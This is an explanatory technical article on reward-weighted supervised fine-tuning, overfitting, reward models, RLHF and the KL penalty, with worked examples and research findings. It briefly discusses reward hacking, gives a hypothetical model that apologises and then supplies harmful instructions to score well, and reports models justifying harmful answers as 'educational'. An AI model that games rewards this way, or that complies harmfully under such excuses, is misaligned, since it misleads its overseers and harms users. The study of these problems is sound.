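# Reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning and overfitting in alignment training

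## What reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning is

Reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on example responses, weighting each one in proportion to a score for its quality. Developers use it in alignment training, the stage at which they try to make a model behave as people want. It follows the same training procedure as ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has the model imitate every example equally. It takes its use of scores from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training raises the probability of those that score well. Some researchers also credit reward weighting with limiting overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

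### Language models and SFT

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$, and it builds that probability up from tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the text:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so training that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely. A model that has moved nearly all its probability onto a few answers has lost its response diversity.

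SFT takes a set of prompts with example responses, which people or another model have written, and adjusts the model's parameters so that those responses become more probable. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(y\mid x)],$$

the average negative log-likelihood of the examples. A response with probability 0.5 contributes a loss of about 0.7 and one with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives every example probability one. At each step the training program computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Over several epochs the model meets the same responses several times.

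In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives two practical details about ordinary SFT, without a reward. The loss usually covers only the response tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining, partly to prevent overfitting to the narrower data.

It is still hard to predict how far the effects of SFT will extend beyond its training examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small model on maths solutions with boxed final answers, then asked it questions unrelated to maths. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When the training responses also opened with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. With an irrelevant filler sentence there instead, the rate was 62.5%, which they cannot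 explain. They also cite a 2026 finding by Engels and Nanda that filtering SFT data for safety often fails to remove the bad behaviour. Filtering is the crudest kind of reward weighting, since it keeps some examples and drops the rest, and finer kinds may fail in the same way.

### Reward models, RLHF and the KL penalty

A reward model is a second model that gives a response a numerical score, $r(x,y)$. Its training data are judgements. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper in this line, people picked the best of four responses to the same input. The more common format now is a pair, one response that the judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

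$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. A lead of one point then corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Only differences matter, as Lambert points out: adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences as they were.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. In its standard form RLHF maximises

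$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. If $p$ splits its probability evenly between two responses and $q$ splits it 90 to 10, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about 0.37. RLHF compares the model being trained with a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model after SFT, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from it.

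*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) says the penalty preserves what the reference model had already learned and counters reward hacking, in which the score rises even though the responses are poor. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty preserves the diversity of what the model generates. RLHF therefore includes an explicit safeguard against collapse. It also requires a lot of computation. Du and colleagues count as many as four models that have to run together (the one in training, the reference model, the reward model and a "critic" that estimates expected reward), and new responses have to be generated throughout training. Reward weighting is appealing largely because it avoids this setup.

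### The weighted loss

Reward-weighted SFT changes one thing in the SFT loss. It multiplies each example's term by a weight $w(x,y)$:

$$L_w=-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,w(x,y)\,\log p(y\mid x)\,].$$

Suppose the data hold two responses to the same prompt, A with weight 3 and B with weight 1. The gradient of the unweighted loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\nabla\log p(A)+\nabla\log p(B)\big],$$

and with the weights it becomes

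$$-\tfrac12\big[3\,\nabla\log p(A)+\nabla\log p(B)\big].$$

The direction in which each example pulls the parameters is the same as before. A simply pulls three times as hard.

Suppose a toy model can give only these two answers and has a single parameter $z$, with $p=\sigma(z)$ as the probability of A. The slope of the unweighted loss in $z$ is $-(1-2p)/2$, which is zero at $p=1/2$, so a model that starts at even odds stays there. The slope of the weighted loss is $-(3-4p)/2$. At even odds this is $-1/2$, so training moves probability from B to A until $p$ reaches $3/4$. Unweighted training on a dataset with three copies of A and one of B would lead to the same probability.

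The formula is ordinary SFT when every weight is 1, and filtering when each weight is 0 or 1. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) points out that curating a dataset for fine-tuning amounts to giving each response a reward of 0 or 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, uses "reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning" for the version that weights each response by its reward if the reward is positive and by zero otherwise. *RIFT* (2026) also keeps low-scoring responses and gives some of them negative weights, which lower their probability. Weights below are zero or positive unless stated otherwise.

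The scores behind the weights commonly come from one of three places:

- **Human ratings.** These can be a plain mark of success or a grade on a scale. Qin and Springenberg turn grades into weights by counting how many quality thresholds a response passes, so that one which passes three appears in the training data three times.
- **A reward model.** It can score any number of responses once it exists, with whatever errors it has picked up from its own training data.
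- **An automatic check.** For maths this might compare the final answer with a known solution. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored Python code by the number of style violations per character that a standard tool reported, and other text by the amount of personal information that a detector found in it.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning needs a formula to convert scores into weights. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 10. Both models predict the same preferences, because only the difference in score counts. But using the raw scores as weights would favour the better response by 3 to 1 under the first model and only 1.2 to 1 under the second. The usual remedy is the exponential weight $w=\exp(r/\beta)$, which is always positive and turns a given difference in score into a fixed ratio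 of weights, set by the temperature $\beta$. A response that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight at $\beta=1$, 7.4 times at $\beta=0.5$ and 148 times at $\beta=0.2$. When $\beta$ is low, reward weighting comes close to training on only the few best responses.

Methods also differ in how much text each weight covers. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) weights every turn of a conversation by the reward for the whole conversation. Korbak and colleagues weight each sentence or line of code separately.

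### From robot arms to language models

The method is older than today's language models. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) set out to teach a robot arm to move its hand along a given path. Many combinations of motor commands produce the same movement, and some waste less effort than others. The arm executed commands with random noise added and received a reward for each. The algorithm transformed the rewards into positive numbers and used them as weights in a least-squares fit of the controller to the commands. The weights had to be positive because the derivation, which builds on Dayan and Hinton (1997), treats them as an unnormalised probability distribution.

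In simulation, a three-jointed arm took about two hours of real-time training to follow a figure of eight, with motor commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. A seven-jointed arm took about six hours and tracked its path almost as well, though its commands were further from the optimum. From the start, Peters and Schaal recommended reward weighting for its stability, because it learns smoothly, without jumps that could be dangerous in a heavy machine.

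*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) restated the procedure as maximum likelihood with exponential weights, which amounts to the weighted loss above, and made two changes. It reused data from earlier rounds of training, and it subtracted a baseline from the reward, equal to the expected return in each situation. The difference is called the advantage, and the weight becomes $\exp(\text{advantage}/\beta)$. The baseline scales all the weights within one situation by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. Across situations, it stops those where every action earns a high return from dominating the fit. In language models, the equivalent of such a situation is a prompt to which nearly every answer scores well.

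Peng and colleagues derive the method by looking for the policy that improves most on the one that generated the data, subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the two. The temperature $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit, and a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the data. They report that the weights, though always positive, occasionally became so large that gradients exploded, so they capped the weights at a maximum.

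In 2023, Korbak and colleagues applied both algorithms to language model pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens and compared the two kinds of weights with filtering and other methods. Du and colleagues later derived a weighted SFT loss from the RLHF objective and named it Variational Alignment with Re-weighting. Another weighted fine-tuning loss comes from He and colleagues, who describe it as following the work of Peters and Schaal and then Peng. They reported better alignment and greater stability than with RLHF.

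### The claim about overfitting

Du and colleagues say that overfitting and unstable training still limit Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They propose reward-weighted SFT to address both problems, and they claim gains in stability and effectiveness, but not less overfitting. Shifting from one benefit to another in this way is common, and it obscures three separate claims.

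One claim is that weighting improves the training target. In the toy model, the target moved from even odds to three to one, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether A's score was justified. Another claim is that weighting stabilises optimisation, meaning that the loss stays within bounds and no step moves the model far in the wrong direction. We can check this from training curves, without new prompts. A third claim is that weighting narrows the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training data and on new data. Testing this requires measurements on both, because the gap can widen even when the test score rises. If weighting raises accuracy by ten points on the training prompts and by five on new ones, the model is better but the gap is five points wider.

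A statistician would probably take the claim that a method "limits overfitting" to be about the gap between training and held-out performance. Lambert's *Lecture 9* uses the word this way, for a model that memorises its examples while its accuracy on held-out data falls. Other papers use the word differently. *InfoSFT* (2026) is concerned with pushing each observed response towards probability one when other answers would have been just as good. Wu and colleagues, whose Dynamic Fine-Tuning takes its weights from the model's own probabilities, describe overfitting to rare responses that the model must match exactly. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) infers possible overfitting from a jagged curve of entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), the reward model overfits, and its test loss can worsen after a single epoch. Reward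 weights cannot correct this last problem, because they are based on the reward model's scores and so carry over its errors.

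## What overfitting means in alignment training

Researchers use "overfitting" for four faults in alignment training: memorising the training responses, producing too little variety in responses, failing to generalise a behaviour to new prompts, and exploiting errors in the reward. A method that fixes one fault can leave the others unchanged or make them worse, so researchers who make a claim about overfitting have to specify which fault they mean and how to measure it.

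### Four faults and their measures

In the textbook sense, overfitting means memorising the training data. Developers usually measure it by held-out loss, the SFT loss on prompts and responses they kept out of training. If training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, the model is memorising.

A model gives too few kinds of response when its answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than they should. An exercise in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has readers try several learning rates and look for the one at which the model overfits and produces "template-shaped slop". One measure is entropy,

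$$H=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x),$$

which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. A cruder one is to sample a number of answers to one prompt and count the distinct ones. For questions with a checkable answer there is pass@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At $k=8$ the first still has 50% and the second has 99.6%.

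Developers have to test whether a behaviour generalises by using prompts with a different subject, a different language, or instructions that never appeared in the training data. Held-out loss is a poor substitute because held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples. A behaviour can also generalise too far, as it did in the model that boxed its answers to questions unrelated to maths.

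Detecting exploitation of the reward requires comparing the measured reward with a better estimate of quality, such as human ratings. Lambert distinguishes this problem, known as over-optimisation, from overfitting. He calls it a problem of measurement rather than generalisation, because the reward model's scores improve on validation prompts too, but users are no better off.

In practice the two overlap, because the reward model can memorise its training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an example. Workers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each response could appear in as many as eight updates. Processing all the pairs from a prompt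 together solved the problem. Researchers working on *HelpSteer3* (2025), a collection of human feedback, stopped reward-model training after one epoch because they feared overfitting.

### A model that refuses in stock phrases

Suppose developers want a model to refuse harmful requests. They collect 1,000 such requests and pair each with a refusal picked at random from four stock sentences. A model that learns the data well gives each sentence a probability of 1/4. Its loss is $\log 4$, about 1.39, on both the training requests and new ones, so there is no sign of memorising. Suppose also that it refuses harmful requests on subjects absent from the data, answers harmless questions normally, and gives refusals that deserve the reward they get. Its only fault is that it always refuses with one of the four stock sentences, where a person might explain the refusal or suggest something else.

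Suppose the developers now train for many more epochs, until the model has memorised which sentence went with which request. Training loss approaches zero. On a new request, the model assigns probability 0.97 to one sentence and 0.01 to each of the others. Because the pairing was random, the favoured sentence is correct only one time in four, and held-out loss climbs to about 3.46. By the textbook measure, this model overfits badly. But a user who sends one harmful request gets a stock refusal from either model, and so has no reason to prefer one to the other.

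One of the remaining two faults is a failure to carry the behaviour over, as when a model refuses a request in English but complies with its French translation. The other could arise if the reward came from a program that checks for the word "sorry". The model could then apologise, give the harmful instructions anyway, and score well on both old and new prompts.

### When held-out loss and human ratings disagree

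The InstructGPT team fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration responses. The model overfitted after the first epoch, as measured by held-out loss, but further epochs improved both its reward-model scores and human preference ratings. The team therefore chose its final SFT model by reward-model score on validation prompts.

The stock refusals suggest why this can happen, though the paper does not test the explanation. Held-out loss depends on how probable the model finds the wording that one worker happened to choose, while a rating depends on whether the response is good. A model that has become too sure of one good wording therefore has a high held-out loss but still gets good ratings.

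A rise in held-out loss is weak evidence that behaviour has got worse, and keeping the loss low does not show that a method produces better behaviour. People who rate one response at a time also cannot notice when a model would give the same response every time. Practice still varies. *HelpSteer3*, for example, reports training its SFT models for one epoch and keeping the checkpoint with the best validation performance, which for one model came at step 1,400 of 1,858.

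Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more recent parallel in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths solutions with long written-out reasoning, and compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, keeping the number and size of training steps the same. The model trained for eight passes scored 61.7% on a maths competition, against 48.0% for the single pass, and 59.9% against 46.8% on graduate-level science questions, which were outside the training data. Clear overfitting appeared only when they doubled the usual learning rate, held it constant and trained for 16 passes. Scores then fell broadly, even in maths. Long reasoning is harder to fit than a short answer, so a model trained on brief refusals would probably overfit sooner.

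### Does SFT memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that SFT fails to generalize. It uses two tasks, each with a text version and a version with images. In GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. In V-IRL, it follows directions through real streets. The team trained an 11-billion-parameter model under one rule and tested it under another. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For navigation, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Two further tests changed only the visual input.

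| Change between training and test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Black suits to red suits, images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New York to other cities, images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The scores are percentages. For the changes of rule they count solved problems in GeneralPoints and correct single steps in V-IRL.

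SFT made the model worse on every changed task, while reinforcement learning made it better. The paper's title is slightly misleading about what went wrong. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the capacity to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but the table shows performance under changed conditions, which reflects how well a skill transfers.

They also report limits to the advantage of reinforcement learning. The training started from a model that had already been through SFT, and without that step every run they tried on the text version of the card game failed. When the starting model had been through far too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule. The procedure also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker, and much of the gain depended on this feedback. Performance under the new card rule rose by 5.99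 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a 7-billion-parameter model solved 98% of puzzles, but it solved none when the prompt told it to use other symbols for the moves. They then ran a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program still accepted only the old words, and success rose back to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instruction about which commands to use, which had never varied in training. When the training prompts used random words for the four moves, the model solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar commands.

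Varied prompts helped much less on Chu and colleagues' card test. When face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, Lin and colleagues' two models scored only 7% and 6%. No training example had used a number above 10, so the test required unfamiliar arithmetic as well as attention to a new rule. Adding worked reasoning to the training responses raised both models' scores to 89%, compared with 80% and 76% for reinforcement learning.

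That comparison somewhat favors SFT. The worked reasoning came from another model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning, and wrong answers were filtered out. Lin and colleagues also used the test scores to choose which checkpoint to report, taking the one with the best average. One of their reinforcement learning runs was a weak baseline, solving only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even with the familiar commands.

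The amount of data is another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning often trains on several responses per prompt, while SFT in these comparisons may use only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on maths problems and tested them on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning, with eight responses per problem, raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem scored lower than reinforcement learning. SFT came close when it used as many correct responses as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. When they also included about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers, SFT matched or outperformed reinforcement learning.

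The last step matters for reward weighting because a correctness filter would have discarded those 98,000 responses, which Hou and colleagues suggest still contain useful correct steps. Formatting may also explain some of the original shortfall. On one test with up to ten options per question, where guessing earns about 10%, several of their SFT models scored below 4%. A model scores that low only if it often fails to give its answer in the form the scoring program expects.

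Ren and colleagues found that the length of training also matters. After one epoch, their model had improved at maths but little elsewhere, and it did worse on some tests. Over eight epochs, its scores in several other subjects fell, then rose above where they started. Coding went from 37.5% to 55.1% and science from 44.1% to 63.3%. Data quality also mattered. When the training data was instead short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the coding score fell to 20.4%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing even from the good data.

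The same SFT on long reasoning also made the models comply with harmful requests more often. One model would open with a warning, reason that the answer was "for educational purposes", and then supply the details. A rule-based detector found this kind of excuse in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, up from 6.3% before training. Reasoning skill carried over to new subjects while refusals weakened, so a single score for "generalisation" would have hidden the result that matters most for alignment.

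The replies show that SFT does not have to fail in the way Chu and colleagues found. The training objective may still matter, because some of the best SFT data came from models that reinforcement learning had improved. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes to close the gap in generalization between the two methods by filtering the SFT data of models that handle both images and text. Since unweighted SFT can generalize too, an experiment in which reward weighting improves performance on new kinds of prompt still has to rule out that more varied prompts, more responses or longer training would have done the same without weights.

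### Diversity measured against a target

Whether a model gives too few kinds of response depends on how many it ought to give. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a paper from September 2026, take the data as the standard. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

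$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}.$$

Here $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the model. With four equally likely answers, the collision probability $C$ is 1/4, and $1/C$ is the effective number of answers. At $R=1$ the model is as varied as the target. At $R=2$ it has half as many effective answers, and below 1 it is more varied than the target. The stock-refusal model starts at $R=1$ against its own training data. Once it has memorised the pairing, its collision probability on new requests is about 0.94 and $R$ is about 3.8.

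Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(q)-C(p)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The KL divergence on the right is the model's excess loss, meaning its expected held-out loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach. If the excess is 0.01, the collision probability is off by at most 0.1. A model with nearly the lowest possible held-out loss therefore has close to the correct diversity. The bound is of little use for long responses, because the excess adds up over the tokens, and once it passes 1 the bound allows any collision probability.

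They also show why training on limited data can miss in either direction. Write $b$ for the average error of the model's next-token probabilities over many independent training runs. Then the expected gap in collision probability is

$$\text{variance across runs}+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b.$$

The variance and the squared error are never negative, so they push towards repetition. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common tokens, and it can outweigh the other two. Both positive and negative gaps appeared in experiments with small models and artificial languages.

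For human data they used three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They fine-tuned four models of up to about 4 billion parameters to answer as members of particular demographic groups would. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on small datasets sometimes made the ratio worse. The fourth model's ratio on the General Social Survey began at 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 before coming back down.

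The other dataset was CodeNet, a collection of human-written solutions to programming problems. Whole programs rarely match exactly, so the team compared their structure. Two models began too varied, and training moved their median ratios from 0.74 to 0.92 and from 0.84 to 1.00. A model that began too repetitive went from 1.64 to 0.97. The 0.84 figure is uncertain because only 13.5% of that model's outputs were valid Python before training, and the measure ignores the rest.

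These results count against the idea that SFT inevitably narrows a model. However, picking a survey option is much simpler than answering an open-ended request. The value of matching the training data also depends on the quality of that data, since a model trained on four stock refusals can match them perfectly.

### A test for claims of less overfitting

To show that reward weighting reduces overfitting, a study should compare the gap in reward between training prompts and new ones at equal training reward, meaning the average reward of the model's own responses to the training prompts. Otherwise a method can appear to reduce overfitting just by learning less. Suppose reward-weighted SFT ends with a reward of 0.70 on training prompts and 0.66 on new ones, and ordinary SFT ends with 0.80 and 0.72. Weighting seems to halve the gap, from 0.08 to 0.04. But if ordinary SFT had reached 0.70 at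 an earlier epoch, with 0.67 on new prompts, its gap was only 0.03 then, and stopping there would have worked better than weighting. Chu and colleagues matched their methods on computation and Hou and colleagues on the number of responses, but neither match shows whether a method has a smaller gap at equal training reward.

The baseline should be ordinary SFT on the same prompts and responses, with its own learning rate and number of epochs tuned on separate validation data. The comparison should also include filtering by the same scores, to show whether finer weights add anything to dropping the worst examples. Tests for memorising should use new prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, while tests of whether a behaviour carries over should use prompts from elsewhere. Human raters, or at least a scorer that wasn't used to set the weights, should judge the responses in both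 tests, since the reward model would repeat its own errors.

Reward weights change the target distribution, and so change how much diversity the model should have. If two answers are equally common in the data and one has three times the weight, a model that gives it three times as often has learned the target correctly. The relevant diversity ratio therefore compares the model with the reweighted distribution, which is the data distribution multiplied by the weights. Only repetition beyond the level in that distribution is overfitting. A second comparison with the original data shows how much variety the weights themselves removed.

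## How reward weights change what the model is taught

Reward-weighted SFT trains the model toward the same target as ordinary SFT on a dataset where highly weighted responses are more common than in the original. That target can be more or less varied than the original data, depending on whether the reward favours rare or common responses.

### The reweighted distribution

Let $d(y\mid x)$ be the data distribution, the proportion of responses to prompt $x$ that are $y$. For a single prompt, the weighted loss is

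$$L_w(x)=-\sum_y d(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)\,\log p(y\mid x).$$

Write $Z(x)=\sum_y d(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$ for the average weight of the responses to that prompt. The reweighted distribution is then

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{d(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{Z(x)},$$

and substituting it into the loss gives

$$L_w(x)=-Z(x)\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)=Z(x)\big[H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big].$$

The middle expression is the ordinary SFT loss on data from $q$, times a constant. In the last expression, training cannot affect the entropy $H(q)$, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero and the model equals $q$. *SIFR* (2026) derives the same identity for flow models, which turn random noise into data, and describes reweighting the loss as equivalent to reweighting the samples.

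A response that never appears in the data has $d=0$, so no weight can add it to the target. A positive weight, however small, also cannot completely remove a response that is in the data.

The factor $Z(x)$ determines how much each prompt counts in training. A model that could fit every prompt separately would reach $q$ on all of them, and $Z(x)$ would make no difference. Real models share parameters between prompts, so training favours prompts with a large $Z(x)$. Under filtering, $Z(x)$ is the pass rate. If two prompts have the same number of responses, and 90% pass for one and 10% for the other, the first prompt counts nine times as much. Filtering therefore shifts training towards easy prompts as well as good responses.

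### Turning rewards into weights

Suppose a prompt has four equally common responses with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. The usual rules lead to these targets:

| Rule | Target shares (%) | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 2.50 | 1.39 |
| Weight 1 for a reward of 3 or more, otherwise 0 | 0 / 0 / 50 / 50 | 3.50 | 0.69 |
| Weight equal to the reward | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 3.00 | 1.28 |
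| exp(reward/β), β = 1 | 3 / 9 / 24 / 64 | 3.49 | 0.95 |
| exp((reward − 2.5)/β), β = 1 | 3 / 9 / 24 / 64 | 3.49 | 0.95 |

Filtering and the exponential rule reach almost the same average reward, but the exponential rule retains more variety. In general, among all distributions with a given average reward, the exponential rule produces the one closest to the data, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,d)$. When the responses are equally common in the data, this distribution also has the highest entropy.

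The linear rule favors high-reward examples the least here, but how much it favors them depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to every reward would make its shares 22%, 24%, 26% and 28%.

The baseline, here the average reward of 2.5, changes only $Z(x)$. Without a baseline, a second prompt with rewards of 11 to 14 would count about 22,000 times as much as this one, whose rewards range from 1 to 4. Even with a baseline, prompts whose responses differ more in quality count for more. A prompt whose responses all have a reward of 2.5 has $Z=1$, while this one has $Z=1.74$. The extra weight may be useful, since these are the prompts where the rewards separate better responses from worse ones.

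Dividing each weight by $Z(x)$ would make all prompts count equally, and the loss that Du and colleagues derive does this. An exact $Z(x)$ requires a sum over every possible response, so they estimate it from the eight examples in a training batch. They treat the responses to the other prompts as candidate answers to this one, and multiply each candidate's exponential weight by its probability under the reference model. A response to another prompt is usually a very improbable answer to this one, so if the formula is applied as written, the example's own response can supply nearly the whole sum. Its reward then nearly cancels out, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight. Du and colleagues also tried estimating $Z(x)$ from candidates that the reference model had generated for each prompt. This made little difference to the average score over four benchmarks,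 which was 68.32, against 68.42 for the batch estimate, which takes less compute.

### Where the exponential rule comes from

The exponential rule follows from the RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Define

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives $r=\beta\log p^*-\beta\log p_{\text{ref}}+\beta\log Z$. When we put that into the objective, the terms in $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

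$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the model being trained, so the objective is optimized when the model matches $p^*$ and the last term is zero. If the four responses in the table are equally likely under the reference model, the RLHF optimum at $\beta=1$ is the same 3/9/24/64 split.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why this optimum is a distribution when the optimum of plain reward maximisation is a single answer. Without the penalty, moving probability from a worse response to the best one always raises the expected reward, so the optimum gives the response with reward 4 a probability of 100%. This would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. They argue that we would not want a model that can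 produce only one response, even if that response really is the best. The penalty changes the optimum because the KL divergence falls infinitely steeply as a response's probability rises from zero, so giving that response a little probability always reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the expected reward.

They interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $p^*$ is the posterior. A 0-or-1 reward fits the same scheme. If a chatbot must never curse, the target is the reference model's distribution with the cursing responses removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. Filtering has the same target.

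Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation a user may care only about the single best output. They argue, however, that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

Although $p^*$ is a distribution, it can have little variety. In the four-response example, the best answer's share is 29% at $\beta=10$ and 99% at $\beta=0.2$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that common settings, such as weak penalties and equal rewards for every correct answer, specify a concentrated target from the start. Under the formula for $p^*$, two correct solutions with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model, at every value of $\beta$. If the reference model gives one of them 99 times as often as the other, so does the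 optimum.

*SAGE* (2026) makes the related point that rare responses remain suppressed because the update multiplies the reference probability. With $\beta=1$, if the reference model gives a response once in a thousand attempts and that response scores two points above all the others, its target probability is still only 0.7%.

The KL penalty may also be the wrong way to prevent collapse. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the expected-reward objective itself causes the collapse, while the penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the model's probability of the outcome. Training then leads to probabilities proportional to reward, which for the four responses would be the 10/20/30/40 split of the linear rule.

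### Forward and reverse KL

Weighted SFT and RLHF can share the target $p^*$ and still produce different models, because they measure the distance to it in opposite directions. RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The forward divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=-H(p^*)-\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}\,\log p(y\mid x).$$

The first term is constant, and the second is the weighted SFT loss on responses the reference model generated. Du and colleagues derive their method this way.

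If a model can reproduce $p^*$ exactly, the forward and reverse divergences have the same optimum. The direction matters when the model cannot reproduce $p^*$ or when training stops early. Suppose $p^*$ gives 49.5% to each of two good answers and 1% to a bad one, and a very limited model can only spread its probability evenly over all three answers or give 98% to one good answer and 1% to each of the others. The forward divergence is 0.36 for the even spread and 1.59 for the concentrated option, so SFT would produce the even spread. The reverse divergence is 0.91 for the even spread and 0.63 for the concentrated option, so RLHF would produce the concentrated one.

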